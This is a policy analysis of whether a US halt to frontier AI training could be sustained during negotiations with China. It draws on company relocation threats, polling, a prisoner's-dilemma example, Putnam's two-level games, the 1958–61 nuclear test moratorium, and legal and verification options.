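A company that dislikes a law can threaten to leave, and AI companies have done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan, reached an agreement with the state the next month and stayed.

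Some companies that depend on chips have moved abroad. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, miners shipped their machines to other countries, and the American share of the world's bitcoin mining rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August. But a bitcoin machine works anywhere with cheap electricity, and the miners expected the ban to be permanent. An AI developer facing a six-month halt would have to find a site with enough power for tens of thousands of chips that must work closely together, and the halt might be over before it had finished moving.

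Moving abroad would not necessarily free a company from the order. If the order covered American companies' computing abroad, the company would have to become foreign in more than name and take the weights of its best models with it. Export controls apply most clearly to sending weights abroad, and officials who stretched those controls in June to cover ordinary users would be unlikely to overlook such a transfer. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, although the number elsewhere is growing quickly.

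Contracts also help keep the companies from moving abroad. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to four suppliers: Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceXAI. It owes much of that whether or not it uses the compute. If it moved its training to another country, it would pay for chips there while still paying for idle ones at home.

Individual researchers could leave much more easily than companies could. Few would probably leave during a halt of a few months, since they would keep their salaries and could work on safety or build better products from existing models. They might leave if they came to believe frontier work in America was finished. For a short halt, the threat to relocate is mostly a bargaining tactic, and officials could treat it that way.

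### What do voters want?

Polls on a pause have usually found more support than opposition. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov polled about 20,000 American adults on a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Depending on the version of the question, 58 to 61 per cent were in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 adults a more neutrally worded question that month and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

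Later polls asked about rules or safety instead of a fixed pause. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults in spring 2025 to choose between two priorities, 80 per cent chose rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute's figure deserves less weight because it campaigns for such a ban and because few people would approve of a technology described as not yet safe.

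All these polls predate the events of 2026, and respondents did not have to weigh a pause against a fall in their savings or a possible Chinese lead. The polls show that a president could announce a halt without shocking the public. They are much weaker evidence that voters would defend it in its fourth month, because support can fade quickly when expressing it requires no sacrifice.

Votes on data centres are firmer evidence, since people had to live with the result. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count. The industry won only one of these votes, in Harwood, North Dakota. The hostility extends beyond small towns. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, is seeking a pause on new data centres there, EconoTimes reports.

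Opponents of the data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Few were voting on whether a laboratory should train its next model, and a halt would not remove any data centres. Residents might feel cheated if one nearby kept running through a national halt because it was serving customers. But the votes show that the industry can lose badly in public despite its money, and they give local politicians a reason to side against it.

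The companies also could not threaten mass unemployment, the usual political punishment. When a government closes a mine or a car factory, thousands of workers lose their pay and immediately complain to their representatives. Technology companies have done little hiring during the AI boom, according to Capital Economics, and Carollo and colleagues find only small and mixed effects of AI on jobs so far. Most voters would not notice a halt that let businesses keep using their existing models, which is one reason Barnett recommends allowing inference. Voters would notice if they came to count on each new model for medical treatment, for instance, and saw a halt as delaying a cure.

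### Why a rule for everyone is easier to accept

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is also some evidence that they would not fight a halt to the end. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours and did not sue over it, and executives from several companies asked for slower development, though they consistently refused to slow down alone. Neither fact proves that the companies would accept a halt, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties and only a short interruption, and the executives were not asking for development to stop.

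Anthropic makes the same point to investors in its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will limit its pace only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors. He links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. If customers leave a company that is slightly behind for a few months, stopping alone for six months could ruin it.

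A simple example shows the difference. Larkfield and one competitor each earn $10 billion from customers in six months and spend $3 billion of it on training. If only one of them trains, assume that 40 per cent of the other's customers switch to it. Ignoring all other costs, each company is left with the following:

| | Larkfield | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Both train | $7bn | $7bn |
| Only the competitor trains | $6bn | $11bn |
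| Neither trains | $10bn | $10bn |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies train, and each ends up with $3 billion less than if neither had. A rule that binds both gives them an outcome they prefer but cannot reach by acting separately.

Cigarette companies were once in a similar position. In 1969 they offered to stop advertising on American television and radio if Congress would protect them from antitrust suits for acting together. Congress instead banned the advertisements starting in January 1971. The companies saved a great deal of money, and Americans kept buying about as many cigarettes. The companies also wanted to be rid of the free warnings about smoking that broadcasters had to air to balance cigarette advertisements, and the ban took most of those off the air.

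The comparison fails if training does more than move customers between companies. Advertising mostly persuaded smokers to change brands, whereas a better AI model can do work that customers would not have paid earlier models to do. If the next generation of models let Larkfield and its competitor each earn $15 billion instead of $10 billion, each would have $12 billion left after paying for training, compared with $10 billion if neither trained. A common halt would then cost each company $2 billion, and they would lobby against it together.

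Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year suggests that most of its revenue is new spending rather than money taken from competitors. If the leading companies considered only profits, they would therefore probably oppose a halt even if it bound all of them, though far less strongly than an order that stopped only one. Fear of an accident could change their minds, because a disaster caused by any one company could bring public anger, lawsuits and much harsher rules on all of them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warns investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The companies might also accept a halt short enough that they would mostly postpone the new revenue instead of losing it.

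A legal order also gives a chief executive a complete answer to any director, employee or lender who asks why the company has stopped. The order would not bind foreign competitors, and fear of losing to China would be the companies' best argument for ending it.

To reduce the pressure further, the government could announce the halt when markets are closed, publish the end date at the same time, and apply the rule to every developer immediately, so that no company can finish a model while another waits. It could also tell lenders that construction may continue. Investors would still press for an early end, but they would have less reason to panic in the first week. They would then save their main effort for the president's decision on whether to extend the halt.

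## Could a halt last as long as the talks?

Each time a halt comes up for extension, its opponents get another chance to end it. Longer talks require more extensions, and diplomats seldom know in advance how long talks will take. *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on how a president might prepare for a deal with China, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. Its author expects AI talks to begin more like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days. In this scenario, a scramble of two to four weeks leads to an interim deal, which gives negotiators about three months to work on a lasting one.

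### Bargaining abroad and at home

A leader in international talks, such as the president, bargains with a foreign government and also with legislators, industries and voters at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A deal has to be acceptable to both the foreign government and the domestic side. Putnam called the set of deals that a country's domestic side would accept its "win-set".

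If both countries' win-sets are large, they probably overlap and the leaders can find a deal, but if one is small, there may be no deal. A small win-set can also help that country's negotiator, who can truthfully say that people at home would reject anything worse. A president might tell Beijing that Congress will not extend a halt beyond June unless China publishes a matching order, and Beijing would have good reason to believe it.

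Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it accepted at home. A president who lifts a halt after a bad week on the stock market defects voluntarily, while one who loses in court defects involuntarily. Chinese negotiators might struggle to tell which had happened, since an administration that had changed its mind could deliberately defend its order badly in court.

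In Putnam's account, domestic approval normally comes after the leaders reach a tentative deal. A halt during talks reverses that order, because the companies have to accept the halt before anyone knows what they will get for it. Their resistance helps the president only while the halt is in force. If that resistance ends the halt before Beijing replies, the president has nothing left to trade.

Foreign promises can also weaken resistance at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each country some officials already wanted the measure, and the other governments' promises helped them get it adopted. A Chinese halt could likewise help supporters of an American halt, because it would weaken the companies' best argument against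 stopping, which is that they might lose to China.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union had first stopped alone, on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. Western governments dismissed this as propaganda and went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed six months later.

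Meanwhile, experts from both sides had met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from the start of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. He proposed starting the negotiations on 31 October and said he would extend the suspension a year at a time if the two sides set up inspections and made progress on disarmament. Britain made a similar offer. The ten weeks' notice set off a rush to test, and the Americans carried out 37 nuclear explosions in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October.

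The moratorium almost ended in its first week, because the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off on testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped.

No treaty followed within the year, so Eisenhower extended the suspension to the end of 1959. He then announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. Therefore, for its last twenty months, the moratorium rested on separate statements that each government could withdraw at any time.

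The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore kept designing warheads throughout, and with Eisenhower's approval they secretly carried out a few dozen experiments on weapon safety that released almost no nuclear energy. Factories kept producing weapons of existing designs, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, to about 22,000 warheads. A halt in AI training that permits inference would leave a similar gap, since companies could continue their research and use existing models much more widely.

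Scientists who opposed a nuclear test ban also supplied arguments against it. Edward Teller of Livermore promoted the idea that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The physics was sound, and it weakened the confidence people had in 1958 that monitoring stations would catch cheating. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow each year. A government negotiating over AI would likewise depend on its companies' engineers, some of whom would have a financial reason to look for loopholes and the knowledge to find real ones.

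On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, so it must have prepared during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy, who had inherited the moratorium, said in March 1962 that he would never again offer an "uninspected" one. He also complained that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen.

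The three governments still reached a treaty in 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify.

The nuclear test moratorium shows that rivals can stop for 34 months without a treaty, but both governments owned the programmes they stopped. Eisenhower needed no new law to stop testing, and no shareholder could sue him. The laboratories had no customers to lose, and Congress kept paying their staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission still pressed him to resume. An AI halt would involve lawsuits as well as political pressure.

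### How long would the American lead last?

A president who stopped American companies while Chinese ones continued would use up the American lead. Estimates of its current size vary a lot. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, put it at two to three months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic says six to nine in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Test scores can make the lead look even smaller. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Stanford finding that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent, but a difference in scores does not measure how many months of work separate the models.

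If American companies stopped developing AI, China would probably take longer to catch up than the length of the present American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take about a year, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. After a halt, Chinese developers would soon have nothing new to copy. *The Scramble* gives the same reason and a similar figure, ten to fourteen months.

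The AI Futures Project's catch-up time is one and a half to three times its estimate of the lead. If the true lead is only two to three months, the same ratios give a catch-up time of roughly three to nine months. A three-month unilateral halt would use up a quarter of the lead on the AI Futures Project's figures, and all of it in the worst case.

Theft could help China catch up much faster. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep a foreign state out of their systems, so China might steal the model the Americans had stopped at. The group sees this as a reason against racing, though people who want to race conclude the opposite. If China can steal whatever American companies build, racing mostly gives China better models sooner, and a pause spent improving security might even lengthen the American lead.

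Ben Vagle argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down overestimate Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. In September 1961, the month the test moratorium collapsed, American intelligence concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. China's dependence on American models and its shortage of advanced chips support Vagle's view. Even Anthropic, which favours strict controls on China, says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

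The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because satellites that could count missile launchers cannot show what an unreleased model in Hangzhou is able to do. Vagle argues convincingly that a halt of a few months would not give China the lead, but most of these estimates still imply that China would catch up during a halt of about a year. The United States could restart development before then if it noticed China's progress in time.

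The effect of a halt also depends on what it stops. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project models a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, at a company that continues its other research. The median estimate is that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. An order that stopped only the largest runs would therefore reduce the United States' lead by less than a full stop would, but it would also offer China much less.

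### Amodei's condition

On 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join a worldwide pause if it included China and others could verify it. He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", particularly the chances of keeping it in place for long, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), which quotes the post. Anthropic had already said in June that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

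Amodei had sounded more negative a few days before the post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

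Amodei expects a looser slowdown instead. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies. Export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation would hold China back enough to make this feasible, and the Communist Party might slow its own companies because it sees AI as a political threat. The two governments would negotiate only limited restraints, such as incident hotlines and bans on the worst military uses. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

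Lifland would do things in the opposite order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

The two men differ partly over how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and the United States might gain some of that time without China's agreement. Lifland believes it will take many years to make the risk very small, more than the American lead can provide. If he is right, an agreement with China is necessary and worth some risk to get.

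They also differ over whether stopping first would persuade China to negotiate. The events of 1958 give some support to both views. The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in March put pressure on Eisenhower, who made his own offer five months later. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing by October, and both sides stopped only once they had a common starting date.

Anthropic's condition creates a problem over who halts first. The president may need American companies to halt in order to persuade Beijing to do the same, but may be unable to persuade the companies until China halts. The simplest solution is for both countries to stop on the same day.

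### A calendar for three lengths of talks

Suppose talks open on 1 February 2027. If they last three months, about as long as the interim deal in *The Scramble* is meant to last, they end on 1 May. If they last twelve months, they end on 1 February 2028, around the time China might catch up with the United States if the United States made no further progress. If they last thirty-six months, as long as the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they end on 1 February 2030.

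The calendar is based on the assumptions that judges will rule as quickly as they did on the drilling and wind-farm orders, that the next budget deal will extend the Defense Production Act to 31 March, and that a section 708 agreement will take as long as the one during the pandemic. It omits export-control letters because they would not stop domestic training.

| Route | Could begin | A court might block it | Would lapse |
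|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary charter signed by the companies | Within two to four weeks | No order to block, though customers could sue | When companies leave |
| Emergency order under IEEPA | 1 February 2027 | 22 February to 15 March 2027 | 1 February 2028, unless the president renews the emergency |
| Allocation order under the Defense Production Act | 1 February 2027 | 22 February to 15 March 2027 | 31 March 2027, unless Congress renews the Act again |
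| Section 708 agreement | Late June 2027 | Unlikely | June 2032, or when companies leave |
| Limits under the SAFE AI Act, if signed on 1 March 2027 | September 2028 | About a month later | When the regulator lifts them |
| New law with a clause for negotiations | The day the president signs it | Less likely | After 180 days, unless Congress extends it |

If the talks took three months, an order to halt might last only a quarter to half of that time before a judge blocked it. *The Scramble* instead proposes a charter in which the leading companies promise the president not to do certain things and let one another check that they are complying. Because the charter would be an agreement between competitors, it carries an antitrust risk, but customers who sued would be unlikely to win anything before the talks ended.

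If the talks lasted twelve months, the halt would need two successive arrangements. The companies could begin under a charter and move in late June to a section 708 agreement, which would give them a defence against antitrust suits. The government could avoid the months without that defence by starting the section 708 process five months before the talks, and it would lose little if the talks never took place. However, every major developer would have to take part for the whole year, and by the end Chinese models might be as good as American ones.

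Only Congress could make a thirty-six-month halt reliable. A section 708 agreement could legally last that long, but any company could leave it. The SAFE AI Act's limits would take effect in the twentieth month. The talks would outlast the present administration, since a new president takes office in January 2029. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's moratorium, but a president who had campaigned against an AI halt could end it on the first day in office. No estimate puts the American lead over China close to three years, so a halt of that length makes sense only if China stops too.

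### End dates, renewals and release clauses

A fixed end date reassures investors and makes an order easier to defend in court. It also gives China a reason to stall, since its negotiators could prolong the talks until the American halt ran out while China used the time to catch up. The drafters could reduce this problem by making the first period short and allowing a longer one only after China had also halted development.

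Renewal by Congress would reassure Beijing more than a presidential promise, because a vote would show that the halt has support beyond the White House. But with 180-day periods, Congress would have to renew the halt twice to cover twelve-month talks, the second time for only the last five days, and six times to cover thirty-six months. The companies would lobby before every vote. A better law might allow 180 days at a time while the halt was only American, and a full year at a time once China had verifiably joined.

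An automatic release clause would free American companies from the halt if China did not reciprocate. This meets part of Amodei's condition and limits how much of the lead a president can lose. Choosing the trigger is difficult. If any sign of Chinese training ended the halt, a company that wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to spread rumours of cheating. A strict clause would also have ended the test moratorium in its first week, when the Soviets conducted two tests. Because Eisenhower chose to overlook them, the moratorium lasted almost three more years.

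The clause would work better if the halt ended by default and continued only on evidence of compliance. For example, it might end after 90 days unless the president certified to Congress that China had published a matching order and given inspectors access. A rumour could not end the halt early, and Beijing would know what it had to do and by when. The president would still have some room to overlook a minor breach. However, even 90 days could be too long if the lowest estimates of the lead are right, and a president who believed them would want both halts to start together.

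Parallel halts deal with the fear of falling behind, but would also keep China in second place. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most obviously advanced chips. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would strengthen Washington's negotiating position. That is plausible, but the United States can trade the controls for concessions only if it is willing to relax them.

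Each side would also need a way to check that the other had halted. *The Scramble* proposes relying at first on spies, satellites and inspections of the few data centres large enough to matter. The AI Futures Project is less confident and warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. That would be easy to verify, but it would also stop most inference, so it would meet far more political resistance than a halt on training alone.

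Preparation before the talks could therefore determine whether the companies can afford a halt that can be verified. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss the subject in their September dialogue. IFP, a technology policy think tank, recommends using that dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Neither step would require anyone to stop training yet.

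The drafters would also have to plan the restart. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power can pile up under an international agreement and lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapses. If the halt expired for every company on the same day, each would start its largest training run, with more chips and better methods than before. The order could instead raise the limit on training in steps over several months. *The Scramble* asks who should approve the restart, because some people will profit from resuming and others from never resuming. The president could give that decision to officials with no stake in either outcome, but the companies would have to trust them before agreeing to stop.
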